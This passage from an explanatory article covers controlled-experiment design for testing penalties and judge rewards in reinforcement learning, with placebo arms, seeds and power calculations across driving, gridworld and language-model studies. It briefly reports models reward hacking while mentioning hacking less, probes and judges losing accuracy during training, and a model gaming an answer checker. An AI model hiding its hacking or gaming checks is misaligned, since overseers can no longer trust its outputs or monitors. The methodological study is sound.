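- The agent gets worse at the task. A regular test without the loophole or the penalty will show this. In 12 of the 670 runs behind the November study, training collapsed, usually into answers that made no attempt at the problem. False flags can cause this by making an honest failure earn less than an empty answer. A driving agent may instead just become less active.
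- Flags become rarer without a matching fall in misbehaviour. In the small training run from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, for instance, the model talked less about hacking while its solutions showed more signs of it.

The last sign can be hard to recognise. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a probe's catch rate on a stored set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed many hacks if the model had started hacking later. The problem looked like a drop in false alarms because the model never hacked during the run, and the probe went from flagging about 60% of its answers to almost none. Testing a probe on stored examples reveals this decline because training changes the internal activity that the probe reads. An external judge doesn't change during training, so testing it requires fresh answers from the current agent.

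A second language model is a weak substitute for human labels in these checks. In three of the runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that had not taken part in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that the nine judges together are equivalent to about two independent votes. For code, running the real tests on a random sample of answers avoids the problem.

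## Designing a control with the same training and no penalty

Even if the judge stays reliable throughout training, the agent may have changed for reasons other than the penalty. Compared with the agent it replaces, a penalised agent has often had more training steps, new data, different reward constants and more tuning, any of which can change its behaviour.

Whittingham's cat experiment has most of these problems. The robot trained for 26 million extra steps, two constants in its reward changed between the rounds, and Whittingham reports no second robot that had the same training without the verdicts. The verdicts probably account for most of the large rise in cat survival, but the smaller changes are harder to attribute. In the second round, survival rose by 3.3 points and the robot found the fruit 4.2 points more often, but another 13 million steps under the old constants might have produced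 the same gains.

Nait El Barj and Sautory came closer to a fair comparison in their cheese maze, because both agents trained for the same number of steps. The training settings came from an earlier study of the same game with its ordinary reward, so tuning probably didn't favour GPT-4's feedback either.

But the two mice did not draw on the same information. The reward model learned from 158 episodes in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, while the cheese in the training mazes was always towards the upper right. The treated mouse never trained in those more varied mazes, but its reward depended on what had happened in them. Two more mice would help to separate the effect of the varied mazes from the effect of GPT-4's preferences. One would get a reward model trained on the same 158 episodes with the preferences shuffled, which keeps the varied mazes but removes GPT-4's judgments. The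 other would get a reward model trained on GPT-4's real preferences about episodes from the ordinary training mazes.

### Five versions of one run

The missing cat experiment would start from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the robot that had learned to find fruit, and continue its training in five ways, called *arms*. All five arms would use Whittingham's final constants and run for 13 million steps.

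| Arm | What happens to an episode's reward | Compare with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Every verdict is "approved" | Starting robot | More steps and new constants |
| Constant | Every reward shrinks by the same factor | Plain | Smaller rewards |
| Shuffled | Verdicts go to random episodes in the batch | Constant | Random cancellations |
| Judge | Each episode gets its own verdict | Shuffled | Information in the verdicts |
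| True record | The reward is zero exactly when the cat died | Judge | Errors by the judge and reward model |

The plain arm is the matched control. It uses the new reward formula rather than the original task reward, so the robot still earns 0.1 for running out of time. The constant and shuffled arms are placebo controls.

At the start, the judge approves about 39% of episodes, so the constant arm multiplies every reward by 0.39. This scales all returns equally, so the best policy stays the same. Subtracting a fixed amount at the end of each episode instead would give the robot an incentive to finish later, because a discount factor below 1 makes later losses count for less.

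Under GRPO the constant arm is unnecessary. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge's score adds nothing to the ranking of answers if it is the same for the whole group, and dividing by the standard deviation also removes the change of scale. Shuffled verdicts, however, can have a large effect. If all four answers in a group are correct, the plain arm learns nothing from them. But if a shuffled verdict cancels one answer's reward, that answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58.

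In the shuffled arm, an episode keeps 39% of its reward on average, whatever the robot did. This is the same as in the constant arm, so the two arms differ only in randomness. The batch has to be large because an episode that gets its own verdict back from the shuffle still receives information about what the robot did. In a batch of four, this would happen a quarter of the time. The default batch in Whittingham's software is 2,048 steps, or about 178 episodes at the original length, so it would happen less than 1% of the time.

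Shuffling can also make the placebo more disruptive than the treatment. The robot in the judge arm learns to spare cats, so its approval rate climbs above 90%. The robot in the shuffled arm may go on killing them, in which case it keeps losing most of its rewards until the end.

Animal researchers solved a similar problem with *yoking*, in which one animal's actions determine what happens to both it and a second animal. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, yoked pairs of copies of a small language model. One copy usually earned a reward for giving a particular pair of answers in a simple game. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. In the cat experiment, approvals in the shuffled arm could still be random but match the judge arm's approval rate at the same point in training. The constant arm would use the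 same rate.

The true-record arm shows how much better a perfect judge would have done. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a simulated spacecraft that had to land on the left, a requirement missing from its ordinary reward. With a language model as the judge, the spacecraft learned to favour the left in all five runs but landed in only 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. Without the 92% figure, a reader might have blamed the low landing rate on the training method. The gap would probably be much smaller for the cat, because its judge was right about 98% of the time.

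A sixth arm could reverse the verdicts, but it can't replace the plain arm, because an agent can be very sensitive to a signal that doesn't help it. *LocusRL* (2026) reports an experiment on competitive games that flipped only the sign of an added reward. The flipped reward badly damaged play in all three seeds, but the reward with its proper sign did no better than no added reward.

Experiments on language models can use finer placebos. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave agents extra training in predicting what they would see next. The placebo arms used shuffled targets, random words or random tokens, and another arm did the same amount of computation with no target. The placebos matched or beat the real targets. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) kept the rewards random in every arm and varied the training questions, so any difference between arms has to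 come from the questions. These were real mathematics problems, the same problems with their words shuffled, or strings of random tokens.

The cat experiment would take about 250 hours, or ten and a half days, on Whittingham's laptop. Five arms with five seeds each make 25 runs, and the laptop took ten hours for a run of 13 million steps. The reward model already exists, so nobody would have to buy more verdicts.

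### An invented result

Suppose the experiment gave the following survival rates. These numbers are made up.

| Robot | Cat survives | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Starting robot | 38% | |
| Plain | 45% | 7 points |
| Shuffled | 55% | 10 points |
| Judge | 94% | 39 points |

Comparing the first and last robots would make the judge appear responsible for all 56 points. Using the plain arm as the baseline reduces that to 49, and using the shuffled arm reduces it to 39. The constant arm could help explain the 10-point difference between the plain and shuffled arms. If the constant arm scored 47%, smaller rewards would account for 2 of those points and random cancellations for 8.

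Meaningless verdicts might lead the robot to kill fewer cats by making its behavior less fixed, so that it more often takes an equally short route around the cat. They might also make it worse at finding the fruit, and a robot that wanders off in the wrong direction kills fewer cats. The experiment should therefore also count how often the robot finds the fruit with the cat still alive.

The split of 7, 10 and 39 points may not hold in another setting, or even with another judge. If every route to the fruit crossed the cat's tile, loosening the robot's habits would save few cats. If the starting robot already spared 90% of them, no ingredient could add more than 10 points. The ingredients can also interact. Random cancellations added 10 points when the verdicts carried no information, but they might add nothing when the robot can learn from real verdicts.

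Even in this one experiment, the judge's share of the improvement depends on the scale. It looks larger when each reduction is measured as a fraction of the remaining deaths than in percentage points. Plain training cuts deaths from 62% to 55%, a reduction of about a ninth. Shuffled verdicts cut the remaining deaths by less than a fifth, and real verdicts cut what is left by almost seven eighths.

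### The same amount of what?

Two runs with the same number of steps can have different numbers of episodes and rewards. At 11.5 steps per episode, the length before feedback, 13 million steps make about 1.13 million episodes. At 20.7 steps, the length after the first round, they make 0.63 million. Since the reward arrives at the end of an episode, the faster robot would receive 1.8 times as many rewards. Matching the number of episodes instead would give the slower robot about 23 million steps.

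Equal steps do not guarantee equal learning either, because an algorithm can reuse each batch a few times or many times. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated racing cars with feedback from CLIP and compared them with two control sets trained without it, all for a million steps. One control set used 40 rounds of updates per batch, the same as the cars with feedback. The other used only 10 and started with a slightly different penalty multiplier.

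Whether CLIP appeared to reduce or increase catastrophes depended on the control. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its collision cost was more than four times the permitted amount. Catastrophes made up 8.0% of test episodes with CLIP, 18.3% with the unmatched control and 2.5% with the matched control. With only the unmatched control, Tetteh and Fleming could have reported that CLIP cut catastrophes by more than half. They don't conclude from the matched control that CLIP made driving more dangerous, since that control had only two runs and none of the cars completed even one stage of the route.

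For language models, the amount of training can also be measured in tokens. If a penalty leads to longer answers, the penalized run processes more text than a control with the same number of answers. If a run discards flagged answers, fewer answers contribute to each update, so the control should discard the same number at random.

Computing time matters because running the judge slows training. CLIP added 24% to 34% to the training time in one of Tetteh and Fleming's driving simulators. In another, where training without CLIP needed no pictures, training with it took about 4.5 times as long. If the aim is to decide how best to use a fixed amount of computing time, the plain agent should get the saved time as extra training. To test whether the penalty changed the behaviour, researchers should instead match the steps and updates, and report the other quantities so readers can see which ones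 differed.

### Why the agents still see different data

Reinforcement learning agents produce their own training data, so the data in matched arms starts to differ after the first update. A robot that has begun to avoid the cat visits different tiles, practises detours and runs into different problems. Schulz's pairs behaved very differently even though both copies in each pair received identical rewards. The copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the rewarded combination of answers in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while their twins gave it in 634.

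For most purposes this is part of the penalty's effect and needs no correction. It matters to someone asking whether the penalty changes the agent's experience or what the agent learns from the same experience. In a second experiment, Schulz wrote the answers in advance, so both copies trained on identical text with equal numbers of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. A similar test with the cat would train every arm on the same stored episodes, though probably not with PPO, which needs fresh data from a policy close to the current one.

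The designer can at least remove accidental differences by drawing up one long list of starting positions for the robot, fruit and cat and giving it to every arm of the experiment. Sharing a random seed is not enough, because once one robot takes an extra step, the arms use their random numbers at different moments and the later layouts no longer match.

### Count runs, not episodes

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Whittingham tested each robot on 10,000 episodes, which is enough to estimate that robot's survival rate to within about half a percentage point but doesn't show how another robot would have performed after the same training with a different seed.

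The variation between runs can be as large as the effect under study. Tetteh and Fleming trained two sets of cars with the same configuration in three driving settings, and the catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7 to 8 points. In the hardest setting, the apparent benefit of CLIP was 12.2 points.

Pairing the runs helps. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), seed 1 of every method starts from the same random state, and so on up to seed 50. The analysis then averages the 50 differences. With *n* pairs, an average difference $\bar d$ and a standard deviation *s* of the differences, a simple 95% interval is

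$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where *t* is 2.78 for five pairs. Here are five invented seeds behind the invented averages above.

| Seed | Plain | Shuffled | Judge | Shuffled − plain | Judge − shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 52 | 93 | 22 | 41 |
| 2 | 61 | 58 | 94 | −3 | 36 |
| 3 | 37 | 51 | 95 | 14 | 44 |
| 4 | 54 | 59 | 94 | 5 | 35 |
| 5 | 43 | 55 | 94 | 12 | 39 |

The information in the verdicts adds 39 points, with an interval from about 34 to 44. Shuffled verdicts add 10 points, with an interval from −2 to 22, so that effect may not exist. A million test episodes per robot would hardly narrow either interval, because the uncertainty comes from training.

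All these runs share one starting checkpoint, so they can't show whether another would respond the same way. Training several starting checkpoints and putting each through every arm would make the design stronger. When comparing several starting checkpoints, Schulz treats each as one observation, however many pairs of copies came from it.

Using few seeds also limits what any test can establish. There are 20 ways to label three of six runs as penalised and the rest as controls, so even if all three penalised runs beat all three controls, that result would occur one time in 20 if the penalty had no effect. Tetteh and Fleming make this point about their own three-seed comparisons.

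A narrow interval from three seeds does not mean much either. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds per task. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

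### The smallest effect worth looking for

A study that finds no difference may simply have been too small. If *s* is now the standard deviation between seeds within an arm and Δ is the true effect, the number of seeds each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For a standard deviation of 5 points, this comes to 16 seeds per arm for a 5-point effect, 44 for a 3-point effect and 99 for a 2-point effect. Few experiments with language models use close to 99 seeds, which is a reason to doubt small reported gains.

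For paired runs, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and the factor 15.7 becomes 7.8. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating *s* from a pilot of about ten seeds and deciding beforehand how large an improvement would matter. In the invented experiment, the differences between shuffled and plain training have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so detecting a 5-point placebo effect would take about 29 pairs.

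*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) applies this kind of limit to its own results. Its intervals accounted only for variation from the choice of test problems, so it added the variation between two control runs and concluded that it could not detect differences smaller than about 3 points. Two runs give a poor estimate of that variation, but ignoring it would have been worse.

### Equal tuning and an independent outcome

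Whittingham changed two constants after seeing the first round of results. That is a sensible way to build a robot, but in a comparison it gives one condition an extra attempt. If five equally good settings are each run once, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best result will typically be nearly 6 points above average by chance. The control needs the same number of attempts, and the chosen settings need to be tested on fresh runs.

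*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) chose its settings on development seeds, froze them, and reported results only from other seeds, without rerunning anything because of a bad score. For a penalty experiment, the settings include the learning rate, the size of the penalty, and the wording of the judge's prompt.

The outcome measure should not depend on the judge or on the added reward. In Tetteh and Fleming's training logs, one group of cars recorded an average return of 63.9, compared with 0.7 for cars trained without CLIP. But 63.6 of those points were the bonus from CLIP, and the return from driving was close to zero for both groups. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, one language model showed an apparent gain of 99% but no real gain, because it had only learned to add the units that an automatic answer checker required.

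Whittingham avoided this problem by counting cat deaths in the simulator. Where no such count is available, people can label episodes from all the arms in random order, without knowing which arm produced each one. They should also record task success and inactivity, because a robot that never moves would score perfectly on safety without doing the task.

### A checklist for reading a paper

- Did an agent without the penalty continue from the same checkpoint for as long as the penalised one?
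- Which quantities did the authors match: steps, episodes, updates, tokens or computing time? How far apart were the others?
- Did any reward constants, prompts or training data change along with the penalty?
- Is there a placebo arm with uninformative verdicts, and did it lose about as much reward as the penalised arm?
- If the judge made mistakes, is there an arm trained on the true record?
- How many separate training runs does each arm have, and do the intervals reflect differences between runs or only between test episodes?
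- If the paper reports no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
- Did the control get as much tuning, and did the final results come from fresh seeds?
- Would the outcome measure stay the same if someone replaced the judge?
- Did the penalised agent still do the task?

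## What controlled comparisons have found

Few experiments include every arm that the cat experiment would need, but several include one or two. Two driving studies by the same researchers come closest to including them all.

### A driving bonus from captions

Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated cars under a cost limit, some with feedback from CLIP and some without. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. OpenAI trained it to give matching pictures and captions similar lists, so a picture of a racing car is more similar to a caption about one than to a caption about a bowl of fruit. CLIP can't answer questions or reason in words about what will happen next.

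On every fourth step, CLIP compared the current frame with captions describing good driving and captions describing danger. If $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the average similarities to the two groups, the car's reward for the step became

$$R' = R + 0.1\,\kappa\,\frac{s_+ + 1}{2}, \qquad \kappa = \big|2\sigma(100(s_+-s_-))-1\big|$$

Here *R* is the task reward, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and κ represents CLIP's confidence. If the similarities are 0.25 for good driving and 0.23 for danger, κ is 0.76 and the bonus is about 0.05. Swapping the two similarities leaves κ at 0.76 and the bonus at about 0.05, so a car can earn nearly the same bonus for a frame that CLIP scores as closer to danger than to good driving.

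Tetteh and Fleming also let the danger captions adjust the multiplier, the penalty that rises while collisions exceed the limit. This had almost no effect because the captions contributed at most 0.005 to an update, while the gap between the collision cost and its limit was typically about 15. In practice, the cars with CLIP differed from the others only in the small bonus.

The main tests used the MetaDrive simulator at three levels of difficulty, with heavier traffic and larger maps at the harder levels. Each car trained for a million steps and then drove 50 test episodes. An episode again counts as a catastrophe if its collision cost is more than four times the limit. The last column shows the difference in catastrophe rate between two sets of cars that Tetteh and Fleming trained separately with the same settings.

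| Setting | Seeds per arm | Without CLIP | With CLIP | Change in points (95% interval) | Gap between identical sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 (+5.3 to +35.3) | 7.5 |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 (−8.8 to +14.0) | 6.8 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 (−21.8 to −3.2) | 8.2 |

On Hard, nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with CLIP than without it, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The increase on Easy is larger but comes from only three seeds per arm. Tetteh and Fleming could not explain the increase. Traffic and map size both changed between the two settings, so they could not tell which caused the results to differ.

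The cars with CLIP were also less active. On Hard, the share of episodes with no collisions and hardly any reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. A car that barely moves can't cause a catastrophe. Excluding those episodes, the catastrophe rate was 33.3% without CLIP and 27.2% with it. That is a drop of about 6 points instead of 12, which is smaller than the gap between two identical sets.

Idling could also explain most of the improvement in average return on Hard, from −653 to −468. If the nearly idle episodes had returns of about zero, the others averaged about −690 without CLIP and −655 with it. These corrections are rough, because the cars may have idled mainly on the roads where they would otherwise have crashed.

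Both arms had the same number of training steps and the same cost limit, so extra training can't explain the result on Hard. But the comparison doesn't show whether the cars needed CLIP's assessment of the road or whether any small bonus would have had the same effect.

### What the score responded to

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, tested what CLIP's score measured. They used racing cars that had trained without CLIP, so the cars could not have learned to influence the score. In 180 episodes with 130 separate contacts, CLIP's confidence dropped about 20 steps before a contact. The drop appeared even relative to moments when obstacles were equally close, so the score contained some warning of a contact.

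The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far away and 0.34 when it was close, and the smaller drop could be chance. If the score detected obstacles, the drop should have been largest when one was near. Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test the difference between the two drops.

They then rewrote the four captions about good driving and scored the same frames again. The table shows how much the frames' similarity to each set of captions changed before a contact.

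| Captions | Example | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 |
| Negated | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 |
| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 |

Adding "not" made almost no difference. The result for the absurd captions was slightly too uncertain to rule out no change, but it was in the same direction. The score seems to depend mainly on whether the frame looks like a racing car on a track, and much less on what the caption says. A car that drifts off course no longer fits that scene and may soon hit something, which would explain why the score drops before contact even when no obstacle is in view.

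This applies to one version of CLIP with one set of captions. With a larger version, similarity to the danger captions did rise before contact, although Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether obstacles caused the rise.

The drop in CLIP's confidence before contact also depended on the camera view. On the racing track, it appeared in the driver's view but not clearly in the other three. In MetaDrive, which shows the car from above, Tetteh and Fleming found no change before contact in 600 episodes with 416 contacts, even though this was the simulator where CLIP seemed to make driving safer.

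### The same bonus with a constant score

Next, Tetteh and Fleming trained cars on MetaDrive's Hard setting with two placebos. One fixed the confidence at 0.85, its average in earlier driving. The other replayed confidence scores from a different episode, which varied realistically but were unrelated to the current road. All arms used the same training settings, and each car drove 200 test episodes.

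| Confidence used in the bonus | Seeds | Catastrophes | Episodes over the cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 28.1% | 35.3% |
| From the current frame | 10 | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Always 0.85 | 15 | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| From another episode | 15 | 21.0% | 26.3% |

The constant bonus led to fewer catastrophes than no bonus, a difference of 10.6 points (*p* = 0.036). A difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the constant bonus had no effect. Tetteh and Fleming chose this as their main comparison before training. The true effect may still be smaller than the measured one, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 13.3 points or more.

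In this experiment, a car that received the same confidence on an empty road and in front of a truck did at least as well as one that received CLIP's real confidence. The drop from 28.1% to 19.2% is therefore not evidence for the claim that CLIP made the cars safer by recognising hazards.

The 1.6-point difference between the real score and the constant was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.71), but that doesn't show the two are equally good. Working backwards from the *p*-value gives a 95% interval of very roughly 7 points in favour of the real score to 10 points in favour of the constant. The real score could therefore have prevented a substantial number of catastrophes, or caused some. None of the comparisons with the replayed scores was conclusive either.

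Holding κ constant may also have left some visual information in the reward. The bonus multiplies κ by a term that depends on the frame's similarity to the captions about good driving. If CLIP still calculated that term from each frame, the cars with constant confidence kept some feedback about the road, though probably very little, because the term changes much less than κ normally does.

It is unclear why a nearly constant bonus would reduce catastrophes. If a crash or an arrival can end an episode early, a bonus on every step rewards the car for prolonging the episode, which could encourage cautious or idle driving. Counting nearly idle episodes in all four arms would test this.

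### A reward for format only

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that improves language-model agents by training them to predict the results of actions. One test used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The model received an action, such as going to a countertop, and had to predict what the game would display next. It earned a reward of 1 if its prediction was close enough in meaning to the real text and 0 otherwise. A separate model measured the closeness by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, so the test didn't use an LLM judge.

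A model trained this way might get better at the game only because it has seen more of it or has learned the required answer format. The control model therefore trained on the same data with the same training budget, but received a reward for any correctly formatted answer, even if the prediction was wrong. Other runs replaced the similarity measure with a judge model, Qwen3-235B, which compared each prediction with the real text. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and in τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks.

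| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Predictions scored by similarity | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Predictions judged right or wrong | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Predictions graded by the judge from 0 to 1 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

Format and exposure to the game explain little of the improvement. In ALFWorld, they account for 2.1 of the 19.6 points.

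However, the run that rewarded only format probably learned less than its amount of training suggests. The method uses GRPO, which learns from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt. Once the model reliably wrote well-formed answers, nearly all of them would have earned the same reward, and learning would have almost stopped. The control is good evidence against the format explanation, but it doesn't test what happens when a model keeps changing in response to meaningless rewards. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers would have tested that.

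In the runs with a judge, right-or-wrong verdicts were no better than the format reward in either test, and graded verdicts left the ALFWorld agent performing far worse than with no training. In one example, the judge gave full marks to a prediction that the next text would describe the contents of the countertop, though the prediction named no objects. The model could earn reward with vague predictions like this without learning anything about the game.

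### The same run with the penalty switched off

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, tested a penalty for repetition in ALFWorld. Their agent often got stuck, for instance by repeating a command when the game kept replying "Nothing happens." They subtracted a fortieth of the reward for success whenever a step produced text that had already appeared in the same episode. A program finds these repeats by exact matching, so this penalty doesn't come from a judge either.

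In one controlled comparison, two copies of a small Qwen model were trained with PPO for 100 steps. The copies had the same settings, random seed and sequence of games, and differed only in the weight of a penalty, which was zero for one of them. Each copy then played 128 episodes in familiar rooms and 128 in new ones.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar rooms | 39.1% | 57.8% |
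| Success in new rooms | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated observations in familiar rooms | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Repeated observations in new rooms | 61.8% | 36.6% |

This rules out extra training, different data and different settings as causes of the gap. The timing also fits the intended mechanism. After 50 training steps, the penalised agent already repeated itself less during training (51.5% of steps against 66.1%), but the two agents' training success rates were still about equal and diverged later.

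But each arm was run only once, and another pair of runs might differ by much less. The penalty was also tuned more. A weight of 0.1 made training unstable and 0.01 made no difference, so 0.025 was the best of at least three values tried.

The comparison also lacks a third, placebo arm that penalises equally many steps at random. This would show whether the agent needed to know which steps were repeats. Early in training, an agent without the penalty repeated an observation in about 33 of its 47 steps. At a fortieth of the success reward per repeat, the penalty would have taken away 0.8 of that reward. A penalty that large could teach an agent to finish sooner, whichever steps it falls on.

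### When random rewards improved mathematics

The best-known case of a placebo reward improving a model comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Without the second result, readers would naturally credit the whole 29.1-point gain to the reward for correct answers. The same random rewards often failed to improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

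Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far a probability can move in one round. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, and the limit is 20% in either direction. Random rewards push both tokens up and down equally often. The limit keeps the rare token between 0.008 and 0.012. It also keeps the common token from falling below 0.72, but its upper bound for that token is 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1. The limit therefore restrains the common token's falls but never its rises, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

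One such habit was writing out a solution as computer code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training on rewards that contained no information about the answers. Its score rose because its code-like answers were correct more often than its other answers.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues support part of this account. They trained the same model on similar problems with two algorithms that lack such adjustments, and random rewards did not change its performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, reports that the limit makes a model more confident under random rewards, but that greater confidence alone doesn't produce the gain. It argues instead that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

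Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The benefit of random rewards also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

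The starting score is also disputed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that much of it came from the model adapting to the prompt template. Without the template, the untrained model already scored about as well as the trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. If the prompt lowered the untrained model's score, some of the 21.4-point gain was recovery from a bad prompt.

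Memorised answers can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports such gains on newly generated problems with OLMo-2, a model family in which Shao and colleagues had often found none. It compares two checkpoints of one model, from just before and just after the start of a later training stage with more carefully selected data. Both were trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5.

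The answers and rewards were identical, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Another experiment varied the prompt. Training on meaningless strings of tokens produced large gains in some runs if the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem, but not if the whole prompt was meaningless. *Probe with Participation Trophies* concludes that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model has but rarely uses.

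The paper's most striking results come from its best runs. One run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that group of 16 runs was 4.5 points. The averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards do, because picking the run with the highest test score uses information about correct answers, even if the rewards did not.

A random-reward control doesn't perfectly isolate the value of correct feedback either. For Qwen2.5-Math, subtracting the gain with random rewards from the gain with correct rewards leaves 7.7 points. Gao (2026) argues in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* that this subtraction is biased because it combines two effects. Rewarding correct answers can teach a model something, but it can also make the model settle on the answer it already gives most often. Rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer would have the second effect without an answer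 key, so it is a useful extra control. In a later version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend including uninformative rewards as a control and testing several model families.

### Where the content of the feedback mattered

How much of the improvement a control reproduced varies widely. The table gives gains in percentage points, and the driving gains are reductions in catastrophes.

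| Experiment | Gain with real feedback | Gain with the control | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, constant confidence | 8.9 | 10.5 | All |
| Mathematics, random rewards | 29.1 | 21.4 | 74% |
| ALFWorld, format only | 19.6 | 2.1 | 11% |
| τ²-Bench, format only | 6.9 | 0.3 | 4% |

The controls are not equivalent, since the format reward probably stopped changing the model early, while the random rewards kept changing it. The pattern still has a plausible explanation. Qwen2.5-Math already had a habit that led to correct answers, and training only had to make it more common. The cars could already avoid collisions by hardly moving. The ALFWorld agent had to learn what its actions would reveal, and a format reward contained no information about that.

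Two earlier results also show that the content of feedback can matter. The reduction in toxic text disappeared when Cao and colleagues rewarded random tokens. Llama refused far more questions about former capitals after Yue and Vance reversed twelve verdicts, and this result is especially clear because nothing else about the verdicts changed.

The content of the feedback should matter most when a penalty is meant to discourage behaviour that the task rewards. The driving and mathematics tasks already favoured the desired result, because collisions counted against the cars under the cost limit and making a good habit more common raised the model's score. When harmful behaviour earns more task reward than harmless behaviour, penalising both equally still leaves the harmful behaviour with the higher total reward. Results from Wong and colleagues' coding benchmark are consistent with this, since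 small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, although those penalties were weak rather than random.

An uninformative penalty could still reduce harm by making the agent less active, as the CLIP bonus may have done. Corrective experiments therefore need a placebo arm too.
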